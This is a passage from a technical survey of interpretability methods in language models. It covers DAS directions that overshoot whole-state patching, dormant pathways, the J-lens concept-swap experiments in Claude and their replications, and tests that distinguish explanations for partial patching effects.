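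They trained single directions at this site on 90 tasks in fourteen models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. When trained with cross-entropy, the direction had an effect larger than the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. The median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. They then trained again from the same initial directions, changing only the objective, to a squared error that penalised effects above or below the total effect. The resulting effects were a median of 3.0% away from the total effect.

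An unrelated change of noun does not explain why the effect of the direction learned by DAS exceeds the total effect. Some tasks in the experiment changed more than the concept being tested. In tests of subject-verb agreement, for example, "senators" became "minister", which changes both the noun and its number. The whole state could therefore carry other differences that pull against the answer, and DAS would be right to leave them out. To test this, Tanyel and Ayvaz built pairs in which only the number changed. DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 84 cases, by about as much as before, and changing only the noun had no average effect on the output. These pairs cannot separate the concept of number from the plural form of the word.

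Inside the network, the gap can be much larger. In the earlier film review, patching the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 produces only 9% of the total effect, while patching along a DAS direction there produces 86%. Much of the direction's effect depends on attention. The last word normally attends little to "cherished", but the learned direction changes the state so that a later head attends to it. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention at the base run's values, the direction's effect fell to 9%.

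They repeated the comparison across 18,221 combinations of layer and word region in six models. DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, DAS changed the output, mostly by small amounts, even though whole-state patching showed no reliable positive effect. A squared-error loss that targeted the total effect overshot here too, because a single site normally produces only part of that total. When they used the same loss to target the effect of whole-state patching at each site, the excess mostly disappeared.

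These excesses affect published comparisons. CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 language tasks, ranks methods by the size of their effects. DAS scores a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as whole-state patching, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the maps for six models, DAS led because it had larger effects than whole-state patching at the same places, so the ranking does not show that DAS finds better places. The excess is less clear for a sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b, which had a published score of 109.8% at a site where whole-state patching must score 100%. A re-run gave 114.7% with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so chance could explain that excess.

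### Dormant pathways

A learned direction can have an effect even where the whole state has none. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how with a network of three hidden neurons that copies its input x to its output:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first neuron is disconnected, because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, because it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output.

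We can now patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ by 4 in the first neuron and by 0 in the second. The patch splits this difference equally, adding 2 to each neuron, which changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the third neuron, because the patch uses the difference in the disconnected first neuron to activate the dormant second neuron, which affects the output.

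The first-order rule is exact here because the network is linear. The mixed direction has an effect of 4, the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 has an effect of −4, and the third neuron has an effect of 4. These effects add up to 4, the effect of patching the whole hidden state. Patching the first two neurons together has no effect because the effects of the first two directions cancel. Patching the mixed direction alone has an effect only because it leaves (1, −1, 0)/√2 unpatched.

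Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They trained DAS to find a direction in the layer 8 MLP for the IOI task's position signal, which indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. This MLP sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but seems to contribute little to the task. Its 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neuron space are disconnected.

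They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names in the first clause. "Mary" is the right answer in both, but transferring the position signal should make the name movers copy "John" instead. The score is the percentage by which the right name's lead falls. At 100%, the two names are tied on average, and above 100% the wrong name leads.

| What the patch replaced | Fall in the right name's lead | Answers changed to the wrong name |
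|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its part that the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Replacing the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer, although a researcher who saw only the first row might conclude that the MLP carries nearly half of the signal. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned. They accept the residual stream direction as faithful because removing the ignored part barely weakens its effect, and because it has a cosine similarity of 0.78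 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that this direction also has a larger effect than the whole residual stream.

Fact editing has the same problem. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions in many MLP layers that, when patched, made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, although patching the entire MLP activation had a negligible effect. They show that patching such a direction is closely equivalent to making a small edit to the layer's weights. A successful edit at a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer originally stored the fact.

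### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call these effects an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024).

They first test the third neuron of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine, by removing the disconnected part of its direction. The output depends on 2·h₂ + h₃, so it responds only to movement along (0, 2, 1). The component of the neuron's direction along this line is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that shorter vector produces only 20% of the original effect, so the direction looks illusory by this test.

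The 20% figure comes from not rescaling the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, and the patch then produces the full effect. But neither version of the test separates the genuine direction from the mixed one in this toy network. With rescaling, the mixed direction also passes, because only one line affects the output. Without rescaling, the mixed direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine direction's 20%.

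Wu and colleagues also argue that a direction with a disconnected part is not suspicious. The directions that earlier layers write to need not match those that later layers read from, so natural activations will usually vary along some directions that have no effect.

Their criticism of the experiments is more mixed. They regard an accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find any structure, compared with about 70% for their own direction in the residual stream. They also note that a 50% fall in the right name's lead can be trivial, as when its probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. But the average lead in the IOI task is about 3.5 logits, so the MLP direction's 46.7% reduction is about 1.6 logits. This effect is real but usually too small to change the answer.

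The factual experiment is easier to criticize. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may not work for any other fact. The IOI experiment avoids this problem because its test sentences used new names, objects and templates.

Both sides accept the measurements and the algebra behind them. Makelov and colleagues show that a learned direction can produce a sizeable effect in a component even when replacing the whole component does not. As they acknowledge, they cannot rule out that the MLP contains two real signals that cancel, although the result with random weights makes this less likely. Wu and colleagues show that a disconnected part is not a reliable sign of a false direction. They would treat a well-supported case as evidence of hidden causal structure in the network. That is reasonable for a claim about what the MLP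 could be made to do, but the −8% from replacing the whole MLP is better evidence than the 46.7% of what it does on ordinary IOI sentences.

### States that the model never produces

Activating a dormant direction puts the network into a state that ordinary inputs do not create. Many interventions do this, even simple ones. For example, suppose that natural states fill a disc of radius r in two dimensions. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (ICLR 2026) proves a general version of this result for almost any shape. It also measures departures from natural states in practice for average-difference vectors, sparse autoencoders and Boundless DAS.

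A departure from natural states is harmless for claims about the output if it doesn't change any downstream result. If W is the next weight matrix and v is a change with Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, and the unusual state has the same consequences as a natural one. A claim about single weights could still be wrong, because the individual products inside the multiplication may change even when the output doesn't.

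Departures are harmful when they activate a hidden pathway. In the earlier circuit where an average difference switches on a normally silent unit, each class has two kinds of input.

Adding the average difference changes the classification of both kinds of class B input to class A. For one kind, this happens through a unit that natural class A inputs also activate. For the other, the entire score comes from the silent unit. The success rate alone therefore doesn't show that half of the successes provide no evidence about how the network recognises class A.

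A hidden pathway can also have no effect in one context but change the answer in another. In an extended version of the circuit, a separate context value pushes the answer towards a third class, C. In natural states, the answer becomes C only when the context value is above 1, but in one of the patched states the threshold is only 0.75. An experiment that used only contexts below 0.75 would not detect this problem with the patch.

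The researchers added a second term to the DAS objective to keep patched states closer to natural ones. It penalises the distance between the patched state and the average of natural states with the intended variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small weight on this term reduced departures from natural states without lowering IIA. In small synthetic tasks, training on the distance term alone produced alignments that transferred better to new classes. The researchers caution that smaller departures make hidden pathways less likely but do not rule them out.

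### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS only rotates the state, so it assumes that the network stores each variable in a flat subspace. Some variables may be stored in a curved shape, in which case a more flexible map could turn a partial effect into a full one. But a flexible enough map can do this for any hypothesis, even a wrong one.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map between a network's states and an algorithm's variables can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it. The proof needs a few other assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different states at every layer and that, for any output, each layer has a state that produces it. Since every input has its own state, the map can work like a lookup table, treating each state separately and making every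 swap produce a state that gives the required answer.

Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested a simple IOI algorithm, with one variable for the order of the names, on Pythia models of different sizes. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

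The maps failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, which suggests that they had partly memorised the names. Testing on new names and running the same search in an untrained network are both useful checks. A partial effect that holds for new names and cannot be reproduced in an untrained network is stronger evidence than a full effect that fails both checks.

Restricting the map to rotations helps but isn't a complete safeguard. In the same experiment, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's ability much more closely. But Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, and the excesses that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured came from single directions.

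### Comparing a learned direction with the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check in three steps for any learned effect:

1. Patch the whole state at the same site. Do this alone and also together with one other region of the same layer, to see how much the site adds there. Use the larger of the two effects as the reference.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
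3. If the reference is not reliably above zero but the learned effect is, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch while holding attention at its values from the base run, to test whether the effect depends on redirected attention. The whole check takes at most five patched runs per pair of prompts.

A ratio near 1 does not prove that the direction is right. In the two-dimensional example, the directions at 0° and 45° both have an effect of 1, but only the first is the direction along which the two runs differ. The check applies to patches but not to steering, which has no source state to copy.

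For the film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the check gives these results, with effects as percentages of the total effect:

| Site | Learned direction | Whole state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 31% | 50% | 0.62 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 53% | 54% | 0.97 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 86% | 10% | 8.5 |
| Last position, after the last layer | 298% | 100% | 2.98 |

The first three results are all partial effects when compared only with the total effect, and the 86% looks closest to success. But compared with the result for the whole state, the 31% is too low, the 53% is about right, and the 86% is more than eight times too high. A higher dose might raise the 86% to 100%, but it would only enlarge an effect that the model does not produce at that word.

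## Concept swaps in Claude that worked only some of the time

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) reports many concept swaps in Claude that changed the answer as predicted and many that did not. Follow-up tests explain some of the failures, but not those with number words.

### How the J-lens finds a direction for each word

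The word directions used in the swaps come from a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Suppose we make a small change to the residual stream at one layer and token position. The change passes through the later layers and alters the final residual stream at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that relates the two changes. Gurnee and colleagues average it over token positions and a thousand prompts:

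J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying the final residual stream by the output matrix W gives the logits, so the rows of WJ are the J-lens vectors, one for each vocabulary token. Ignoring the final normalisation step, the vector for "spider" is the average gradient of the "spider" logit. A small step along this vector makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "spider" now or later in the text.

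On a single prompt, the gradient also reflects how that prompt uses the concept. Averaging gradients across prompts removes most of this prompt-specific part and keeps what the contexts share, but the average may not match the direction the model uses on a particular prompt.

We can also use the same matrix to read the residual stream, since WJh gives a score for every word. In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the highest-scoring words make little sense, and in the last few they match the next token. In the layers between, they often name concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. Gurnee and colleagues call these middle layers the workspace, after a neuroscience theory that the brain broadcasts a small amount of information to many processes at once.

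There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions in the residual stream, so sums of them can produce almost any state. The J-space is therefore limited to the states that a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, can produce when added in nonnegative amounts. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest such state. These components account for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

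### Swapping spider for ant

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". To do so, it has to identify the animal, and "spider" appears among the top J-lens words in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the answer changed to "6".

For two vectors, the swap formula given earlier simplifies to

h_new = h + α(c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

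where c_s and c_t are the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the state, v_s and v_t are their vectors, and α is the strength. If the state contains 6 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", an ordinary swap (α = 1) moves 5 units from one to the other. A double-strength swap (α = 2) moves 10, which leaves −4 units of "spider" and 11 of "ant". If the two amounts are equal, the swap does nothing at any strength.

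Gurnee and colleagues then tested 50 prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, choosing each replacement concept at random from the same category as the original. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer implied by the new concept became the model's top prediction, so a swap that moved that answer from 500th place to second would count as a failure. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

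A successful swap could also be misleading if the "ant" vector already contained some of the answer "6". To check, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate concept with direct swaps of the answer at different depths. The concept swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model first uses the concept and then computes the answer from it.

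### Countries succeed and number words fail

If many later computations use the same representation, swapping it should change all their answers. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that the swap could have changed at most one answer if each type of question relied on its own representation of the country.

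The full experiment covered four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four questions and twelve swaps per question in each:

| Category | Successful swaps at ordinary strength |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals combined | 34 of 96 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |
| All | 76 of 192 |

Some groups of swaps succeeded much more or less often than the overall rate of 40%. When a swap failed, the model usually gave its original answer, but the answer the swap was meant to produce often appeared lower in the ranking. Gurnee and colleagues infer that many swaps pushed the model's internal state in the right direction but not far enough. Doubling the strength raised the number of successful swaps to 101 of 192, which supports this explanation for some of the failures.

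Success also depended on how strongly the original concept was present before the swap. This "workspace loading", measured as the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the concept's J-lens vector, was highest for countries and lowest for number words.

Low loading could mean that the model represents the concept somewhere else, but the swap formula would produce much the same pattern even if every vector were correct, because a small c_s gives a small swap. Doubling a small swap may still leave it too small. A fairer comparison would make every swap the same size, whatever the loading.

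### The part of a concept outside the J-space

A J-lens vector might capture only part of the representation the model uses for a concept. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues estimated a vector for each intermediate concept another way. For example, they averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied China in different ways and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split the result into a J-space component, made from up to 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder.

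The J-space component held only 10% to 15% of the variance, but it carried most of the effect on 90 two-step prompts:

| What the researchers swapped | Answers changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Single J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space component | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates clamped | 6% |

Using up to 25 vectors instead of one hardly changed the success rate, so the failures on these prompts are probably not caused by the single-word vector leaving out related words.

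The clamp held the concept's J-space coordinates at their values from the original run. Without it, later layers could detect the change in the remainder and write the new concept into the J-space. The fall from 28% to 6% suggests that most of the remainder's effect passed through the J-space.

However, the clamp also preserves the original concept. If the prompt implies China and the researchers swap the remainder to France, for example, the J-space still represents China. The 6% therefore measures how often the remainder overrides an intact J-space, which is harder than producing the answer when the J-space favours neither country. Setting the J-space coordinates to a neutral average would test the remainder more fairly.

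In a similar experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it. This time they made all the changes the same size and counted a success if the new item reached the top five predictions. Swaps succeeded in 88% of trials with single J-lens vectors, 59% with the J-space component and 5% with the remainder. With the clamp, the remainder's success rate fell to zero. Because the changes were the same size, size alone can't explain the large gap between the component and the remainder.

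### Tasks that the swap does not change

A swap can also fail because the task does not use the representation that it changes. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude eight passages in different languages and swapped the name of the language across the tokens of the question. For a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" had these results:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
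| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through (it does) | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings about equally often in all of these tasks, so its presence did not show whether the model was using it. Continuing a passage requires information about its language, but Claude apparently gets that information in another way.

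Because the swap covered only the question, the model might still have read the language from the passage. A test with line lengths avoided this problem by making the swap at every position. Claude read eleven passages with lines of similar length. When asked for the length of a line, it answered "46" for one passage, and swapping numbers in the forties for those in the sixties changed the answer to "65". The swap also changed its answer from "F" to "S" when it was asked for the first letter of the number. But when Claude continued the text, it broke the line in the same place with or without the swap. The J-lens readings contained almost no number words or digits during this last task.

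The researchers also ablated the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was likely to output next. Over the widest range of layers, this reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but barely affected accuracy on multiple-choice questions or sentiment judgements. Accuracy on maths problems fell less when the model could write out its working.

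Even for a single concept, the effect depends on the task. In one experiment, prompts implied a concept such as France without naming it. Ablating the concept's vector in the early workspace layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France. But when Claude was told to name a different country, the ablation made it about five times as likely to say "France" anyway. A researcher who tested only naming would have concluded that the early representation had no role.

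### Two explanations for the number words

Gurnee and colleagues leave open two explanations for why all 48 number-word swaps failed. Claude may compute with small whole numbers outside the workspace, or it may keep them in the workspace along directions that do not match the J-lens vectors for the number words.

Swapping numbers in an arithmetic problem had mixed results. Given "(4+17)*2+7=", Sonnet 4.5 computes 21, then 42, then 49. Swapping 21 for 63 made 133 the top answer, and swapping 42 for 63 made it 70. Both answers are correct for the remaining steps, so J-lens vectors for numbers can work. But swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect, and swapping the 7 made the answer expected from the swap more likely without making it the top answer.

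The first addition therefore seems to bypass the J-space. The number-word swaps also changed numbers given in the prompt, so they may have failed for the same reason. But the operands could instead lie along directions that the J-lens misses. Another possible explanation for the partial effect of the 7 is that the model combines "+7" into one operation that has no single-word name.

Some failed swaps succeed with better vectors. The J-lens has no vector for a name that spans several tokens, such as "Tchaikovsky". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a "template" for each word by averaging the model's states just before the word was due to appear, then adjusting for how those states normally vary. Swapping the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven template changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German", whereas swapping the J-lens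 vectors for the first tokens of the two names did not.

Number words have their own tokens, so they do not have this problem. But the model might spread a number across "three", "3" and "third", so swapping one would leave the others unchanged.

### An experiment to separate them

To separate the two explanations, researchers need number directions that do not come from the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues already made such directions for arithmetic by averaging the states over prompts where an intermediate result had one value, then doing the same for another value. They added the difference between the two averages to the state at a single layer. In Opus 4.5, adding this difference changed the answer at the same depths where the J-lens showed each intermediate result.

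The two explanations differ on whether many computations share the number's representation. Finding a direction that works for number words would not distinguish them, because the model has to store the number somewhere under either explanation. Clamping the J-lens coordinates would not help either, because both explanations predict that the new direction could work without them.

A suitable experiment would therefore have four steps:

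1. Patch the whole state at the number word from a prompt with a different number, layer by layer, to find where the number affects the answer.
2. Estimate a direction for each pair of numbers, using prompts for three of the four number questions.
3. Swap along that direction on the fourth question, and on a prompt that asks the model to name the number. Use swaps of the same size for every number.
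4. If this fails, estimate the direction again from prompts for the fourth question alone.

| Result | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| The shared direction changes the fourth answer and the named number | The workspace contains the number, but the J-lens vector misses it |
| Only the direction from the fourth question's own prompts works | That question uses a separate route |
| Whole-state patching works, but neither direction does | The number is not stored along a single direction, so the question remains open |

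Testing on a new question is essential. A direction estimated and tested on the same question could simply carry that question's answer.

### Nanda's review and replication

Anthropic invited Neel Nanda to review the work. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he accepts the central claim that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory. He considers the J-lens a useful but noisy approximation of that memory, and expects the noise to matter more when researchers change the model's state than when they only read it.

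Ablating a J-lens vector removes only a fraction of the concept, because the vector's direction is slightly wrong. Researchers can compensate by subtracting more of the vector, but this also moves the activation further sideways, at right angles to the concept. If the vector is 30° away from the concept, removing the whole concept takes 1.33 times the ordinary ablation, and the sideways movement grows from 0.43 to 0.58 of the concept's original size. At 60°, it takes four times the ordinary ablation, and the sideways movement is larger than the original concept.

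Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, with mixed results:

| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Naming an item the model has thought of | Weak but positive effect |
| Questions in several languages | Replicated |
| Recognising misspelled words | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Intermediate swaps had some effect, but answer swaps always did better |
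| Planning rhymes | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

The result for factual questions matters most for interpreting the 54% and 70% success rates. If the vectors for "France" and "Paris" share a general French direction, swapping "France" for another country would partly swap the answer too, even if the model never used France as an intermediate step. Nanda thinks this is unlikely in Claude because swapping the intermediate step works better than swapping the answer in Claude's middle layers. He suspects that the facts simple enough for Qwen included many closely related pairs like France and Paris. He suggests that Qwen's weaker abilities or mistakes in the replication could explain the results for rhymes and arithmetic.

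The group also found four Chinese tokens, with meanings such as "what does this mean", that appeared in the J-lens readings for ambiguous sentences. Subtracting large amounts of their vectors made Qwen miss jokes, but ablating the vectors had little effect. Qwen normally recognised "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun, but in one reply after the subtraction it listed the health benefits of eggs.

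We would expect this if ablation removed only part of the concept. But steering can push the amount of a concept below zero, which ablation never does, and it may damage other processing. The group used the strongest steering that kept the text coherent, and Nanda cautions that such damage is hard to rule out.

### When later passes restore the concept

In a larger replication of the sixteen-question experiment, Wang and Reid (*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, 2026) got results much closer to Anthropic's. On the same Qwen model, 80 of 192 swaps succeeded, compared with 76 in Claude.

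The researchers were mainly interested in looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing each token. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times. Swapping a concept in loops 2, 3 and 4 succeeded in 38% of trials, compared with 21% to 29% when it was swapped in only one loop.

In failed trials where the swap acted only in loop 2, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 by the end of that loop, then fell to 44 by the end of loop 4, while the original answer returned to first place. Wang and Reid conclude that these swaps failed because later loops recompute the original concept from the prompt. A swap only in loop 4 fails because the original answer is already well established by then.

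Doubling the strength, which helped in Claude, reduced Ouro's success rate from 38% to 7%. Swaps of number words also failed in Ouro, in all 48 trials. The similarity of their J-lens vectors does not seem to explain this alone, because the vectors for months are slightly more similar (an average cosine similarity of 0.67, compared with 0.64 for number words), yet 16 of the 48 month swaps succeeded.

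Wang and Reid also compared a narrow ablation with a wide one. The narrow version removed the J-lens direction for the concept named in the prompt. The wide version removed the ten J-lens directions that together best reconstructed the state at each layer and position. They tested only questions that the model normally answered correctly, and counted how many answers stayed correct:

| Model and location | One concept direction removed | Ten directions removed |
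|---|---|---|
| Ouro, loop 2 only | 42 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| Ouro, loops 2 to 4 | 30 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Qwen, middle layers | 26 of 36 | 23 of 36 |

Wang and Reid argue that later loops can restore one missing direction but not ten, so a researcher who ran only the narrow ablation might wrongly conclude that loop 2 does not matter for these questions. The difference between the effects of removing one direction and removing ten is much smaller in Qwen, which runs each layer only once.

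Removing the directions of ten random words across loops 2 to 4 left 37 of Ouro's 42 answers correct, so the number of directions alone does not explain the damage. But random words are usually almost absent from the state, so removing them changes little. The ten chosen directions are highly active and may include the answer or the type of question as well as the concept. A stricter control would remove equally active directions but keep those related to the concept. If the answers were still wrong, this would show that loop 2 carries something essential, but not that it is the concept.

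## Tests that tell the explanations apart

All of the explanations for a partial effect fit the first measurement. They predict different results for further measurements, so a few more runs can usually rule some of them out.

### One patch and six explanations

Suppose researchers think that one direction in the residual stream carries the landmark's identity at the last token of "The Eiffel Tower is in". On this clean prompt, "Paris" leads "Rome" by 2 logits. On the corrupted prompt, which names the Colosseum instead, "Paris" trails by 2, so the total effect is 4 logits. The researchers then patch the clean run by setting the activation's component along that direction to its average over a separate set of Colosseum prompts. This reduces the lead by only 2 logits.

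The researchers also suspect that a later attention head, B, plays some part. Here are six simple accounts of the missing 2 logits:

- Mixed prompts: the patch works completely on half of the prompts and fails on the rest.
- Parallel route: B also carries the landmark, which it reads from another token, and its contribution adds to the direction's.
- Interaction: the direction has a larger effect while B has its clean output.
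- Backup: B contributes nothing in the clean run but restores half of the lost lead after the patch.
- Threshold: the average amount is too small a dose for these prompts, and the output changes steeply around it.
- Imperfect direction: the direction is 45° away from the one that the model uses.

The table shows how far the lead should move under each account, in logits. "B alone" means replacing only B's output with its value from the corrupted run, and "both" means adding the original patch to that replacement. "B frozen" means applying the original patch while holding B's output at its clean value. "Open" means the account leads to no definite prediction.

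| Explanation | Single prompts | Noising; denoising | B alone; both | B frozen | Dose ½; 1; 2 | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed prompts | 0 or 4 | 2; 2 | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Parallel route | 2 | 2; 2 | 2; 4 | 2 | 1; 2; 4 | 2 |
| Interaction | 2 | 2; 0.5 | 3.5; 4 | 2 | 1; 2; 4 | 2 |
| Backup | 2 | 2; 2 | 0; 4 | 4 | 1; 2; 4 | 2 |
| Threshold | 0 to 4 | 2; 2 | 0; 2 | 2 | 0.1; 2; 4 | 4 |
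| Imperfect direction | 2 | 2; 2 | 0; 2 | 2 | 1; 2; 4 | 4 |

Real results will be less tidy than the table. The backup row holds only if the backup responds gradually, because one that switched on abruptly would bend the dose curve. The threshold row holds only if the steep part of the curve lies midway between the two prompts. If it lay elsewhere, noising and denoising would differ in the threshold case too.

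### Checks on the existing data

The first test is to check the individual scores, since they already exist. If most prompts score near 2, the mixed-prompts account is wrong. Scores bunched at 0 and 4 support it, but a threshold can produce the same pattern, because small differences between prompts put some just below the steep part of the curve and others just above it. If a threshold is the cause, a higher dose should also change the scores of the prompts that failed.

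The researchers should also look at the two logits separately. Because the prompts mirror each other, a patch that only erased the landmark would bring the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" to 0. If the patch transfers the Colosseum, it should raise the "Rome" logit as well as lower the "Paris" logit.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) made this comparison on two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the intermediate step alone. Across three small models, this raised the intermediate answer's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the final answer's by 3.7, so the patch did more than erase information.

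Patching the same neurons from an unrelated two-step question reduced the final answer's lead by 85% to 92%, depending on the model, while patching from the matching question reduced it by 152% to 189%. Roughly half of the effect therefore came from removing the original content, and the rest depended on what replaced it. The equivalent control in the landmark example is a patch from a prompt about Big Ben, which should lower "Paris" without raising "Rome".

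Random components are a weaker control. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero while the model answered questions about capital cities. This cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with values from other capital questions had almost no effect either, because those values hardly varied between questions. The model relied on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, and the experiment gave no evidence that they carried information about any particular country.

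### Whole-state patching divides the list

Whole-state patching takes one more run per pair of prompts. If copying the whole state at the last token moves the lead by 4, changing the state there is enough to produce the full effect, and the shortfall comes from the direction or size of the original intervention. This result counts against a parallel route, an interaction with B, or a backup, because each of these would also reduce the effect of patching the whole state.

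If the whole state moves the lead by only 2, the direction already produces all of the effect available at the site, and the researchers should look elsewhere for the rest. If the whole state moves the lead by less than 2, the direction overshoots, which the reporting check from Tanyel and Ayvaz is meant to catch.

After a result of 4, the next test is a dose sweep. If the logits change linearly with dose up to the full effect, the threshold account is wrong. A sharp bend supports that account but does not show that the direction is accurate. Researchers can test the direction by estimating it again from more varied prompts or by adding a second dimension. If the direction was the problem, the effect should grow at the same dose.

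A threshold cannot fully explain a partial effect if the patch copied the entire natural difference at a site that every route passes through, because the same difference is enough to produce the full effect in the corrupted run.

After an intervention gives an effect of 2, denoising is the next easiest test to run. If denoising gives an effect of 0.5, the contributions don't simply add. If it also gives 2, that is evidence against an interaction with the rest of the model as a whole, though interactions with particular components could still cancel each other out.

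Candidates for B are worth testing only after that. Each candidate needs three runs per pair of prompts, so testing 20 heads on 200 pairs takes 12,000 runs, compared with 200 for whole-state patching. The joint effect is 4 for a parallel route, an interaction and a backup, but the effect of changing B alone distinguishes them. It is 2 for a parallel route, 3.5 for an interaction and 0 for a backup.

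Other results can rule B out. If also changing B leaves the effect at 2, B does not supply the missing part. If B's output is the same with and without the original patch, B is not acting as a backup, so there is no need to freeze it. If freezing B lowers the effect below 2, B passes on part of the patch's effect.

### Two explanations at once

Suppose patching the whole state moves the lead by 3 logits. The direction then misses 1 logit that is available at the site, and the last logit depends on something outside the site. The direction could be imperfect and a parallel route could also exist, so correcting only one would still leave a partial effect.

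Two errors can also mask each other. Suppose the total effect on the lead is 4, the whole state moves the lead by 1, and the direction moves it by 2. The site then supplies a quarter of the total effect, and the direction doubles that contribution, but the direction's result alone looks like half of the total effect.

The explanations are harder to tell apart when patching the whole state has an effect of 4 and patching either of two directions at right angles, d₁ and d₂, has an effect of 2. The state may hold two copies of the landmark, one along each direction, or a single copy in a two-dimensional subspace, with each patch covering only one of its dimensions. Either way, the two effects add up to the effect of the whole state, so measuring the output cannot show which explanation is right.

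The two descriptions differ only if different later components read d₁ and d₂. Researchers can test this by patching each direction separately and recording which later heads change. If some heads respond only to d₁ and others only to d₂, "two copies" is a fair description. If the same heads respond to both, the subspace was too small. Without this test, researchers can say only that d₁ is incomplete.

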